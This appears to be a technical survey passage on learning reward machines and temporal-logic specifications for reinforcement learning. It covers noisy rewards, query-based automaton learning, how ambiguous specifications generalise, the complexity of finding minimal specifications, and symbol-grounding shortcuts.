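In some environments, part of the task also can't be inferred from rewards. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe a grid where the agent can't reach the office without passing the coffee machine. The smallest automaton that fits every possible run there omits the coffee, so more runs on that grid can't correct it. They therefore trained on 50 randomly generated grids, including some where the agent could reach the office without coffee.

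### Noisy rewards

Exact fitting fails when rewards are noisy. If the same coffee delivery earns 0.95 on one run and 1.07 on another, no ordinary reward machine fits both. If label sequences rarely repeat, some machine may still fit, but the learner has to keep adding nodes to account for random differences in reward.

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) lets each transition draw its reward from a probability distribution instead of giving a fixed reward. The learner is given a bound ε on the noise and accepts a machine if every observed reward is within ε of the machine's mean for that transition. With ε = 0.1, any mean from 0.97 to 1.05 fits both deliveries. The learner doesn't need the exact distributions, because machines with the same means have the same optimal policy.

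After a counterexample, the learner first tries to correct the means without changing the machine's structure. If that fails, it searches for a new smallest machine. It then sets each mean to the midpoint of the rewards it has seen for that transition, which is 1.01 here.

This tolerance can hide real differences. One transition might give rewards between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.5, and another might give rewards between 0.1 and 0.2 with a mean of 0.15. With ε = 0.5, a single mean of 0.5 fits every possible reward from either transition, so the learner may wrongly treat them as the same. Corazza and colleagues prove convergence only for tasks without such overlaps.

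They tested the method on a mining task with fluctuating market prices and on a farming task. It learned the optimal policy in both, while Xu and colleagues' method timed out because it kept trying larger machines. A third method, which replayed each run to average out the noise, was slower on the mining task and got stuck on the farming task, where the same run rarely occurred twice. With the noise removed, all three methods did equally well. Errors in the labels are a separate problem, which Parac and colleagues address.

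### Finding the relevant events from rewards

Rewards can also show which events matter when nobody has supplied any propositions. In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) look for reward conflicts, in which the same state, action and next state produce different rewards. In the coffee task, the last steps of the runs with and without coffee conflict in this way, so they must start from different nodes or lead to different ones.

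Their program assigns nodes to every recorded step so that no conflict remains. It first minimizes the number of nodes, then the number of steps that change the node, called triggers. For the two runs above, the trigger could be the step into the coffee cell or the step back out, since the failed run contains neither. A run that leaves the coffee cell in another direction and still earns the reward would rule out the step back.

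The learner needs no labelling function, but it must consider far more possible triggers. The grid has up to 432 combinations of cell and move, compared with nine labels. In Hyde and Santos's tests, the agent learned to perform all four office tasks optimally, but total search time rose from 0.1 seconds for delivering coffee to 12,000 seconds for patrolling four locations.

For "deliver coffee and mail", the learned machines had about 3.2 nodes on average, although the full task needs four before completion. The agent sometimes settled on one order for collecting the two items and never learned that the other order also works. Its behaviour was still optimal, but its machine was not input-output equivalent to the true one.

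Rewards along the way made learning much easier in a simulated kitchen, where the agent had to cook, eat and leave. It received small penalties for time spent cooking and a larger reward for a well-cooked meal than for an undercooked one. The program needed about 6 runs and 4 seconds of search when these arrived during the run, and about 22 runs and 1,100 seconds when the agent received the same total only at the end. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* covers a learner with even less information, which sees neither rewards nor labels and chooses which trajectories to extend.

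### Asking a teacher

A learner can get more from each answer if it chooses the questions. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines two kinds of question that suit this purpose. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular sequence belongs to the target set, which here means that the sequence completes the task. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a whole hypothesis and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the teacher returns a counterexample.

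Angluin's L* algorithm combines membership and equivalence queries. The example below applies the version in *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, to the coffee task, whose two working nodes are Start and Carrying. To keep the example small, the only labels are "coffee" and "office".

The learner first asks about the empty sequence, "coffee" alone and "office" alone. None of them completes the task, so it proposes a one-node automaton that accepts nothing. The teacher replies with the counterexample "coffee, office". Since "office" alone fails, having had coffee must make a difference, so the learner starts comparing sequences by what happens when "office" follows them.

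| Sequence so far | Completes the task? | Completes it if "office" follows? | Node |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | No | No | Start |
| office | No | No | Start |
| coffee | No | Yes | Carrying |
| coffee, coffee | No | Yes | Carrying |
| coffee, office | Yes | Yes | Done |
| coffee, office, coffee | Yes | Yes | Done |
| coffee, office, office | Yes | Yes | Done |

Sequences with the same answers share a node. The table also gives every transition. For example, "coffee" followed by "coffee" stays in Carrying. The learner proposes this automaton, and the teacher confirms it. In total, the learner has used two equivalence queries and the answers for 11 sequences.

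If the smallest correct automaton has m nodes, there are k labels, and each counterexample has at most n labels, L* needs at most m equivalence queries and about m²(1 + k) + m log₂ n membership queries. With four nodes, the office grid's nine labels and counterexamples of up to 16 labels, 4 equivalence queries and about 176 membership queries are enough to identify one machine among the billions of that size.

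The equivalence queries are the hard part for a human teacher, who would have to compare the automaton with their own intention over infinitely many sequences. Someone who could do that reliably could probably write the specification themselves. Membership queries alone can't replace equivalence queries, because infinitely many automata agree with any finite set of answers.

### Preferences instead of direct answers

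People often find it easier to compare two options than to score them. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) therefore replaces the membership queries in L* with preference queries. In its algorithm, REMAP, the teacher indicates which of two label sequences they prefer, or that the two are equally good.

REMAP fills a table like the one above with unknowns instead of answers. If the teacher rates two sequences equally, REMAP merges their unknowns. Otherwise, it records which unknown is larger. Once the table determines the nodes and transitions, a constraint solver chooses rewards that fit the recorded order, and REMAP submits the resulting machine as an equivalence query.

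In the coffee example, the table would contain two unknowns, x for "no" and y for "yes", with x < y. If the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the solver can set x and y to 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. More preferences would not determine which pair is correct, for the same reason they can't exclude Double. REMAP relies on the teacher to state the correct reward for each counterexample.

With exact equivalence queries, REMAP always finds the smallest correct machine, using at most n + r − 1 such queries for n nodes and r possible rewards. Hsiung and colleagues also replace these queries with random tests, in which the teacher checks the machine on a sample of sequences. To be 95% sure that the final machine is wrong on at most 1% of sequences, the teacher must check 369 sequences for the first hypothesis and 647 for the fifth. With four nodes and two possible rewards, there are at most five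 hypotheses, so the total could reach 2,540 sequences.

The experiments covered 14 tasks, four in an office grid and ten in a crafting grid, with 100 runs per task for the version of REMAP that uses random tests. As the number of sequences per test increased, the share of runs that recovered the true machine approached 100%, and the loss of reward from using the learned machine approached zero. With exact queries, REMAP used about 0.21 N ln N preference comparisons, where N is the number of different sequences in the table. For 1,000 sequences, that is about 1,460 comparisons, against 1,000 membership queries for L*.

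These results show that preferences contain enough information, but they don't show that people can supply it. The teacher was a program that had access to the true machine and always gave consistent answers. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent answers and more realistic preferences to future work.

The questions are also unnatural. REMAP compares two sequences only by the reward at the end of each. If the true machine gives no reward after a delivery, the teacher must prefer "coffee, office" to the same sequence with one more step, although a person would probably call them equally good. The random tests draw from every possible combination of propositions. The office grid's eight propositions have 256 combinations, only nine of which can occur there.

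Methods for learning ordinary reward functions from preferences tolerate surprising answers better. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), people compare two stretches of behaviour and give a reason. The paper uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B is exp(r(A))/(exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), where r is the total discounted reward. Under this model, a coffee run worth 0.729 would be preferred to a failed run worth 0 only 67% of the time, so a surprising answer is weak evidence and does not rule out the true reward. But the learned reward depends only on the current state and action, which is not enough for the coffee task.

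*RLAF* (2025) works in the opposite direction from REMAP. It starts with a known automaton, uses it in place of a person to rank the agent's runs, and learns a reward function from the rankings. This can make a specification easier to train on, but someone still has to supply it.

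## Which of the fitting specifications does a learner choose, and does it hold in a new environment?

When several specifications fit the data, a learner usually returns the smallest. If they all lead to the same behaviour in the environment the data came from, the choice makes no difference there, but it can matter when the floor plan changes.

### Three objectives in one corridor

Suppose an agent trains in a corridor that runs from a hall to an office. The coffee machine is three moves from the hall, and the office is three moves further on. The agent starts in the hall, and each run ends when it completes the task. A walk down the corridor fits at least three specifications:

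- "Reach the office", or F office.
- "Visit both", or F coffee ∧ F office.
- "Coffee, then office", or F (coffee ∧ F office).

The agent can't reach the office in this corridor without passing the coffee machine, so every possible run either satisfies all three specifications at the same step or satisfies none. More data from the corridor can't distinguish them, as in the similar grid that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues described in 2020. Random actions are also equally likely to satisfy each specification, so a learner that compares these probabilities gives all three equal weight.

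The table shows what an agent would do in other floor plans if it completed each task in as few moves as possible.

| Floor plan | "Reach the office" | "Visit both" | "Coffee, then office" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training corridor | Coffee, office (6 moves) | Coffee, office (6) | Coffee, office (6) |
| Shortcut of 5 moves from hall to office | Office (5) | Coffee, office (6) | Coffee, office (6) |
| Shortcut of 2 moves from hall to office | Office (2) | Office, coffee (5) | Coffee, office (6) |
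| Start 2 moves beyond the office | Office (2) | Office, coffee (5) | Office, coffee, office (8) |

The long shortcut changes the route only for "reach the office", because walking down the corridor is still the quickest way to visit both places. With the short shortcut, each of the three specifications leads to a different route, and the same is true of the new starting point. If the intended task was "coffee, then office" and the learner chose "reach the office", the agent stops bringing coffee once either shortcut opens.

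### Transitions that training never triggers

In the training corridor, the agent never reaches the office while the reward machine is in Start, so the data don't determine where the office transition from Start leads. If it leads back to Start, the task is "coffee, then office". If it leads to Done, the task is "reach the office". If it leads to Carrying, the agent can complete the task without coffee by being at the office twice. "Visit both" needs an extra node for an agent that has been to the office but not to the coffee machine, and the data don't constrain that node's transitions either.

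If training never triggers m transitions of a machine with n nodes, there are up to nᵐ ways to fill them in. The four-node machine for the office grid has 18 transitions, and the original coffee run triggers four of them, so there are 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, ways to fill in the other 14. Some of the resulting machines behave identically, so the number of different tasks is smaller, but it can still be very large.

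Shehab and colleagues' solver must assign a next node to every label, including labels that can't occur at that point in the environment. A reader of the resulting diagram can't tell which arrows the data support. This caused no problem in the patrol task, because the expert's random moves could take it into any room at any stage, and only renamings of the true machine remained. In the coffee corridor, the solver's guarantee would hold for all three tasks, because it covers equal behaviour only in the environment that produced the data.

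### What counts as small

*Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) measures a formula's size by counting its operators and propositions. The table compares this measure with the number of nodes in the smallest automaton.

| Task | Formula size | Automaton nodes |
|---|---|---|
| "Reach the office" | 2 | 2 |
| "Coffee, then office" | 5 | 3 |
| "Visit both" | 5 | 4 |
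| Visit r places in a fixed order | 3r − 1 | r + 1 |
| Visit r places in any order | 3r − 1 | 2ʳ |

"Reach the office" is the smallest specification by both node count and formula size, so a learner that prefers small specifications chooses it in the corridor. The same preference led the learner to merge success and failure in Shehab and colleagues' stack-avoid task. If a demonstration with the five-move shortcut rules out "reach the office", a learner that minimizes nodes chooses "coffee, then office", while one that minimizes formula size faces a tie.

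The last two rows show that formula size and automaton size can differ greatly. The formula for visiting places in any order only lists them, but the automaton needs a separate node for each set of places already visited. No two of these nodes can be merged, because if A is in one set but not the other, going on to visit everything except A completes the task only from the first. For ten places, the automaton has 1,024 nodes, compared with 11 for a fixed order, while both formulas have a size of 29.

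Two learners that both prefer the simplest specification can therefore choose different ones, if one measures the size of the formula and the other the size of the automaton. Suppose every demonstration visits A, B, C and D in that order, and the learners only check whether a specification accepts the demonstrations. Two of the specifications that fit are "visit A, B and C in any order" and "visit A, B, C and D in order". The any-order specification has the smaller formula (size 8 against 11) but the larger automaton (8 nodes against 5). In a building where D is far away, a robot following the any-order specification would skip D, while one following the ordered specification would still go there.

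A richer language changes the ranking again. *FORM* labels a reward machine's transitions with first-order formulas, which can refer to all objects of a kind, as in "visit all yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, then the goal". An ordinary reward machine needs extra nodes to track which yellow checkpoints the agent has visited. The first-order version uses a single transition that applies once the agent has seen all of them, but it has to store every observation made since the machine entered its current node.

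The choice of language also affects whether a learned specification holds in a new environment. If the training grid has two yellow checkpoints, "visit checkpoints 0 and 1" and "visit all yellow checkpoints" fit the same runs. When a third yellow checkpoint appears, only an agent with the second specification, which is first-order, will visit it.

### How hard it is to find the smallest specification

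A learner that prefers small specifications may not be able to find them efficiently. Gold and Angluin showed in 1978 that finding a smallest automaton that fits a set of labelled examples is NP-hard. Pitt and Warmuth showed in 1993 that even approximating it is hard. If the smallest automaton has m nodes, no polynomial-time method can guarantee one with at most mᶜ nodes, for any fixed c, unless P = NP. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (2014) strengthened this to a tight bound, showing that in the worst case a polynomial-time method can't guarantee an automaton much smaller than one that memorizes the examples.

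A 2020 proof by Zhang shows why it is hard to find the smallest automaton that fits a set of examples. The proof uses graph colouring, the problem of giving each point in a network one of K colours so that linked points differ. It turns each point and each link into a label. For a link between points 1 and 2, the examples include "point 1, link" as a success and "point 2, link" as a failure, so the automaton must be in different nodes after point 1 and point 2. Points without a link between them can share a node. An automaton with K + 1 nodes fits the examples exactly when K colours are enough. Three points that are all linked to each other, for instance, need three colours and so four nodes. A fast method for finding smallest automata would therefore also solve graph colouring quickly, and graph colouring is NP-complete.

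Deciding whether a machine of a given size fits is still NP-complete when the learner sees the output after every step. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) prove this in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, even for a single run with two labels and two possible outputs. They join all of Zhang's tests into one long run and separate them with long repetitions of one label, which force the machine back to the same node. The result covers machines with outputs on their transitions, as in a reward machine. They also show that good approximation is hard for several runs, but whether it is hard for a single fully observed run is still open.

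Learning formulas instead has the same problem. Mascle and colleagues study formulas without "not" or "until" over finite traces. They prove that deciding whether some formula of a given size fits is NP-complete if the language contains both "eventually" and "and", which the coffee formula needs. Trying every formula in order of size works for short ones, but their bound on the number of candidates of size up to k grows quickly. With the nine labels of the office grid, it is 56ᵏ, or about 551 million for k = 5.

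*Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) gives a related proof that a fast method for finding small LTL formulas would also solve satisfiability problems. In *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (2024), Bordais, Neider and Roy trace the difficulty to operators that join two formulas, such as "and" and "until". "Coffee, then office" contains one such operator. If the designer fixes in advance how many of these operators a formula may contain, learning LTL formulas takes only polynomial time.

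These are worst-case results, and Shehab and colleagues' solver handled several small tasks quickly. If a learner uses a faster, inexact search, as Xu and colleagues' did, the specification it chooses depends on the search order as well as on the preference for small specifications.

### Evidence from changed environments

Most of the experiments described so far test a learned specification in the environment that produced the data, or in others generated in the same way. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show how a small change to the environment can make a learned objective unsafe, though their example uses a numerical reward instead of a specification. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward for each type of tile from demonstrations of recharging without touching lava. With γ = 0.69, an agent maximizing this reward recharged safely. When they removed one charging tile,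 the best route under the same reward went through lava.

For example, suppose recharging gives a reward of 10, stepping on lava gives −2, and the discount factor is 0.69. A charger three safe moves away gives a return of 10 × 0.69² = 4.8. A four-move route to another charger, with lava on the second move, gives 10 × 0.69³ − 2 × 0.69 = 1.9, so the agent goes to the first charger. If that charger disappears and the safe route to the other takes eight moves, the safe route gives only 10 × 0.69⁷ = 0.7, so the agent crosses the lava.

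A specification that requires recharging and forbids lava doesn't let the robot cross lava for a shorter route, because every run through lava fails. But this helps only if the learner inferred the right specification. If the demonstrations never gave the robot a reason to cross lava, "recharge" alone would also fit them, and an agent pursuing it would take the shorter route through the lava. The example supports yes-or-no objectives over weighted sums, but it doesn't test whether inferred specifications are correct.

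*FORM* reports that its first-order reward machines significantly improve transfer between tasks. This supports choosing a first-order language when the new task concerns all objects of a kind.

### Environments that separate the candidates

To find out which specification is right, a designer needs an environment where the candidates lead to different behaviour, ideally by a wide margin. Suppose the demonstrator's real task in the corridor is "coffee, then office". The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, discounts at γ = 0.9, and chooses once between the shortcut and the corridor.

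| Shortcut | Takes the corridor if the task is "coffee, then office" | Takes the corridor if the task is "reach the office" | Evidence from one such walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 moves | 92% | 34% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 moves | 75% | 4% | 17 to 1 |

Three walks down the corridor are enough for odds of more than 1,000 to 1 in favour of "coffee, then office" with the two-move shortcut, but it takes seven with the five-move shortcut. The longer shortcut is less informative because ignoring it adds only one move, and even someone heading straight for the office might make that mistake.

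A learner needs a different kind of environment to detect prohibitions. If the demonstrator avoids decorations, placing one on the shortest route causes a detour that the learner can observe. The learner still can't tell from the detour whether breaking a decoration ends the task or only carries a penalty.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* uses a more systematic method to choose which histories to examine within one environment. The program samples machines that still fit and looks for a pair of histories that about half of the sampled machines send to the same node and the rest send to different nodes. It then requests the expert's action probabilities after each history. If these differ, the program rules out every machine that sends both histories to the same node, but if they are equal, it can't rule out any machines.

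In the patrol task, 1,152 solutions remained after histories of up to six steps. The program then examined 250 pairs at each further depth. By depth 13, only renamings of the true solution remained in 29 of 30 trials, while choosing pairs at random left 378 solutions on average. The selected evidence took 0.15 GB, compared with 25 GB for all the evidence at depth 9, and the total running time fell from about two hours to one.

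This method can't separate specifications that agree on every history the environment allows. In the coffee corridor it would keep searching, since it stops early only when the remaining machines are the same apart from names. The paper suggests also stopping when they are all policy-equivalent, which would save time but still leave the same three tasks.

A designer could instead choose environments that each rule out about half of the remaining candidates. If each environment has two possible outcomes, separating 268 million candidates takes at least 28 environments. For each proposed environment, the program would have to plan the best behaviour for every candidate in its sample, and someone would then have to build the environment and collect demonstrations there. Random floor plans, like the 50 that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues used in 2020, avoid the planning, but few of them may separate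 the remaining candidates.

Asking a teacher can take much less effort, because the questions can concern label sequences that the training environment doesn't allow. For the three coffee tasks, it is enough to ask whether visiting only the office completes the task and whether visiting the office and then the coffee machine does.

### When the agent already has the right specification

An agent that walks to the office without coffee may have the wrong objective, or its policy may pursue the right objective badly. Checking the run against the learned specification helps distinguish these cases. If the specification accepts a run that the user considers a failure, the specification is wrong. If it rejects the run, the policy failed to satisfy it.

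*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) tests only the policy. Each agent receives the correct LTL formula and correct labels, so it has no objective to infer. The benchmark has 19 variants of three environments: a grid of letters, a simulated robot moving among coloured zones, and a robot arm. In the letter grid and the zones, the target positions change with every run, in both training and testing.

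They compared five methods that train one policy to follow many formulas. The main test used formulas like those in training, which name two or three targets, and new formulas that name five. A typical formula also lists places to avoid along the way. The table shows success rates among the coloured zones. The last column gives a rough estimate of the success rate to expect from the greater length alone, assuming that every target is equally difficult and success at each is independent.

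| Method | Formulas like those in training | New formulas | Expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 4% | 35% |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 63% | 73% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 69% | 85% |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 71% | 72% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 96% | 96% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the declines to new automaton structures and longer sequences of subgoals. By this calculation, length alone could explain the whole decline of DeepLTL, which gives its policy the sequence of subgoals still to complete. Length alone doesn't explain the results of LTL2Action, which encodes the structure of the remaining formula, or RAD-embeddings, which encodes an automaton. These two methods seem to have trouble with unfamiliar structures as well.

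GenZ-LTL, an earlier method from the same research group, gives its policy only the current subgoal, so the policy handles a long new formula as a series of familiar short tasks. It also treats places to avoid as strict constraints, which mattered most in tasks that never end. When agents had to keep returning to five letters while avoiding six others, GenZ-LTL violated the constraints in 3% of runs, compared with 37% for DeepLTL and 56% for GCRL-LTL.

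Even with familiar formulas, success rates fell when a four-legged robot replaced a simple wheeled one, when camera images replaced distance sensors, and when the zones moved. GenZ-LTL succeeded 69% of the time in a test where several robots had to reach zones together, although Guo and colleagues had trained all the policies on single robots.

Training on more varied tasks might help, but many random combinations of task and environment are impossible, such as opening a red door in a building without doors. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) trained agents to follow reward machines in small grid worlds, and those trained on random combinations solved almost none of the test problems. Their method, ATLAS, favours combinations where the agent's expected return is well below the best it has achieved so far, which filters out impossible combinations and ones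 the agent has mastered. It also creates new problems by making small changes to the task and the environment.

Agents trained with ATLAS did far better. One version started with single-room grids containing one object and reward machines with one transition, and still performed strongly on 150 hand-designed problems. ATLAS selects problems that teach the agent to follow a known reward machine, and these don't necessarily help separate competing explanations of a demonstration. If the agent were given "reach the office" when the intended task was to bring coffee there, this training would make it very good at reaching the office, but without the coffee.

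## Can the meaning of the symbols be learned together with the task?

Most of the methods described so far start with a correct labelling function. Without one, a learner has to infer the specification and the grounding together from the data, and the same specification gives different objectives under different groundings. For example, "coffee, then office" sends the agent to the coffee machine under one grounding and to the tea machine under another.

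There are far more groundings than machines. On the office grid, there are 9¹⁰⁸, or about 10¹⁰³, ways to give each of the 108 cells one of the nine labels. Some combinations of machine and grounding also define the same objective. Swapping "coffee" and "mail" in both the machine and the labelling function leaves the reward for every run unchanged, so no amount of behaviour or reward data can show which word is right. A learner that already knows the specification is better off, because it can use the specification's structure to work out what the words stand for.

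### Reasoning shortcuts

That structure may not be enough, because an unintended grounding can still make the specification give the right outputs on the data. Such a grounding is called a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem for systems in which a neural network turns raw input, such as an image, into symbols, and fixed logical rules turn the symbols into an answer. The training data usually contain the inputs and the right answers but not the symbols in between.

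One of their examples is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes each for the other still makes the car stop whenever it should. But if someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would then take pedestrians for red lights and drive on.

Three of the four combinations of "pedestrian" and "red light" mean "stop". The network can map each of these to any of the three without changing the car's action, which gives 3³ = 27 groundings, 26 of them unintended. In general, M combinations that lead to the same answer multiply the number of groundings by Mᴹ. Unlimited training images of every combination would not rule out any of the 26 unintended groundings, because each grounding gives the right answer on every image.

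Marconato and colleagues count shortcuts by going through every map α from true combinations of symbols to learned ones. A map fits if

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g in the data, where β stands for the rules. Subtracting 1 for the intended map gives the number of shortcuts. The count depends on the rules, on which combinations the data contain, on the training objective and on which maps the network is able to learn.

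More varied data can help when the data are incomplete. Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. There are ten ways to read the first pair of digits and six ways to read the second, so 60 combined readings fit the data. In one of them, the network reads 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the readings of 5 and 4, which leaves six possibilities, and adding 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct one.

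A different training objective can also rule out some shortcuts. If the network must reconstruct each image from its symbol, the reading above fails because it maps both 2 and 5 to 4.

Restricting the network can also help. Suppose the task is to tell whether exactly one of two handwritten bits is a 1. Two combinations of bits give each answer, so 2² × 2² = 16 maps from true to predicted combinations fit the answers. If the network has to read each bit separately and in the same way, only the correct map and the one that swaps 0 and 1 remain.

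### Shortcuts that no observation can remove

*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) applies this idea to tasks that unfold over time. It calls a shortcut unremovable if it remains even when the learner sees every possible sequence of symbols with its rewards. Such a shortcut comes from the specification, so better exploration can't eliminate it.

Their example is a grid inspired by the game Minecraft, with a pickaxe, a lava cell, a door and a gem. The agent must reach the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. Exactly one of five symbols holds at each step, one for each item and one for an empty cell. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to replace each symbol with one of the five. A replacement leaves the reward unchanged if it meets two conditions:

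- The three targets have three different target names. Otherwise, a complete run would look incomplete. There are 3! = 6 ways to do this.
- The gem and the empty cell each have the name "gem" or "empty". Under a target name, visiting them would look like progress. There are 2² = 4 ways to do this.

This gives 6 × 4 = 24 maps, the same number that Umili and colleagues' program finds. One of these is the correct map, so the other 23 are unintended.

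An agent using any of the 24 maps would perform the original task perfectly, but it can fail when it uses the same symbols for a new task, such as "reach the pickaxe and never touch lava". The table shows the result for each arrangement of the target names.

| Name of the pickaxe cell | Name of the lava cell | Name of the door cell | Where the agent goes | What it avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pickaxe | lava | door | Pickaxe | Lava |
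| pickaxe | door | lava | Pickaxe | Door |
| lava | pickaxe | door | Lava | Pickaxe |
| door | pickaxe | lava | Lava | Door |
| lava | door | pickaxe | Door | Pickaxe |
| door | lava | pickaxe | Door | Lava |

Only the first arrangement is right, and two of the six send the agent straight into the lava.

Requiring an order removes some of these shortcuts. Suppose the agent must reach the pickaxe and later the lava, and visit the door at some point. The run "door, pickaxe, lava" completes this task. If the learner swaps the names of the lava and the door, it reads the run as "lava, pickaxe, door", which doesn't complete the task, so the observed reward rules out the swap. Every other rearrangement of the target names also fails on some run. The gem and the empty cell remain interchangeable because neither appears in the task, which leaves the four maps that Umili and colleagues report for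 this formula.

The same reasoning reproduces the other reported counts. Visiting two targets in any order leaves 2 × 3³ = 54 maps, and visiting them in a fixed order leaves 27. If the agent must visit two targets in any order and always avoid a third item, eight maps remain. A specification best determines the meaning of the symbols when it mentions most of them and treats each one differently.

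To find the surviving maps, the program starts with all 3,125 and tests them on sequences of one symbol, then two, and so on, discarding a map as soon as it changes a reward. It stops extending a sequence when further symbols can't reveal anything new, for example because the machine has reached a node it can never leave, whether it reads the original names or the replaced ones. This took about one second for the three-target task, while checking each map separately took 668 seconds.

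These counts assume that the learner treats all cells with the same true symbol alike. A network that sees only the agent's coordinates does not have to do this. A 4 by 4 grid with these four items has 12 empty cells and one gem. The network could label each of these 13 cells "gem" or "empty" independently, so 2¹³ × 6 = 49,152 labellings would predict every reward correctly.

### Training a classifier on rewards

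A neural reward machine learns its labelling function from rewards while the agent practises. The agent has the correct machine from the start but doesn't know what any of the symbols look like. For each observation, a neural network outputs a probability for every symbol. Since the symbol is uncertain, the current node is uncertain too, and the program keeps a probability for each node. It updates these with

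qₜ = Σᵢ pₜ(i) × qₜ₋₁Mᵢ,

where qₜ is the list of node probabilities at step t, pₜ(i) is the probability of symbol i, and Mᵢ is the matrix of transitions for that symbol. In this version of a reward machine, the reward depends on the node the machine has just entered, so the node probabilities also give a probability for each possible reward.

In the coffee task, suppose the network gives the first image a 50% chance of showing the coffee machine and the second a 60% chance of showing the office. After two steps, the probability of being in Done is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the agent then receives the reward for a delivery, the loss is −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.2. Increasing either probability reduces this loss, so training raises both. If the agent sees the same office image in a run without coffee and receives no reward, training lowers the probability that the earlier images in that run showed the coffee machine.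 Over many runs, the network settles on interpretations of the images that fit all the rewards.

This works poorly if only complete runs earn a reward. The machine for the pickaxe task has eight nodes, one for each set of targets already visited, and a single reward at the end would reveal only that the last image showed one of the three targets. Umili and colleagues therefore used rewards that increase as the agent gets closer to finishing. These rewards divide the eight nodes into four levels, for zero, one, two or three targets visited.

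They tested the method on eight tasks, with either coordinates or images as observations. The agent trained for 10,000 runs, and the program retrained the classifier every 120 runs. The agent earned nearly as much reward as one given the true labelling function, especially with coordinates. An agent with a recurrent neural network, which has memory but no knowledge of the task, usually did much worse and often got stuck on a poor policy, particularly in tasks with something to avoid.

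The 23 unintended maps would earn the same rewards as the intended one, so high rewards don't show that the classifier learned the intended meanings. Marconato and colleagues describe a check that doesn't need labelled images, in which several networks are trained and the symbols they assign are compared. If each network were equally likely to learn any of the six arrangements of target names, three networks would agree by chance one time in 36. However, networks with the same architecture may tend to learn the same wrong arrangement, so agreement doesn't prove that the names are correct.

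The method also doesn't entirely remove the need for a correct grounding. Something has to recognize the pickaxe to reward the agent for reaching it, and in these experiments the simulator did this. The approach makes most sense when a person or a sensor can judge progress on a task but nobody can write a detector for each symbol.

*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) drops the assumption that the machine is known. The program learns the transitions, the node rewards and the classifier together by predicting the observed rewards. A temperature setting pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the learned machine resembles an ordinary one. The program generally earned more reward than recurrent networks, again with the clearest advantage in tasks with something to avoid. Dewidar and Umili suggest that these tasks are easier to learn from because a violation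 brings an immediate penalty.

They present the learned machine as more explainable than a recurrent network. It is certainly smaller, but its symbols have no names. Five symbols can be numbered in 5! = 120 ways without changing the predicted rewards, so a reader has to inspect the observations behind each symbol to understand the diagram.

The learned machine may not match the task's structure either. In a setup copied from the 2024 paper, Dewidar and Umili found little difference in reward between machines with 5 and 30 nodes. The 2024 tasks included visiting three targets in any order, which takes at least eight nodes to represent exactly. If Dewidar and Umili also used that task, an agent can earn good rewards with a machine that is only approximately right. The experiments also gave the program the true number of symbols, which Dewidar and Umili call unrealistic for many real applications.

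### One classifier for many tasks

A shortcut that works for one task often fails on another, so a learner that uses the same classifier for both can keep only the maps that fit both tasks.

The pickaxe task has 24 maps, and the task "pickaxe, then gem" has 27. The second task fixes the names of the pickaxe and the gem and rules out calling an empty cell "gem". The pickaxe task rules out calling an empty cell "lava" or "door". Together they leave only two maps, the correct one and the one that swaps the lava and the door. Adding a third task that treats lava and doors differently, such as "door, then lava", leaves only the correct map.

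*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) trains one classifier and one policy on 10,000 temporal-logic formulas. The agent receives 1 when it satisfies a formula, −1 when it can no longer do so, and 0 otherwise. The method builds a neural reward machine for each formula, and all the machines share the classifier. Training does not need the graded rewards of the 2024 method, because the variety of tasks provides enough information.

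The agent uses the classifier's most likely symbol to update what remains of the formula, and the policy chooses an action based on the remaining formula and the current image. The positions of the items change in every run, so the classifier cannot memorize one image for each symbol.

The table shows average returns in a grid of items and in a continuous environment of coloured zones. A return of 1 means success in every run. Some tests used new formulas more complex than those in training. The comparison with known symbols uses LTL2Action, one of the methods in Guo and colleagues' benchmark. The last column shows a 2020 method, the only earlier one for learning many formulas without known symbols.

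| Environment and type of task | Test formulas | Learned symbols | Known symbols | 2020 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, several sequences in parallel | Like training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| Grid, several sequences in parallel | Longer sequences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| Grid, with an item to avoid | Like training | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| Grid, with an item to avoid | Longer sequences | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
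| Zones, several sequences in parallel | Like training | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| Zones, several sequences in parallel | More sequences | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.138 |
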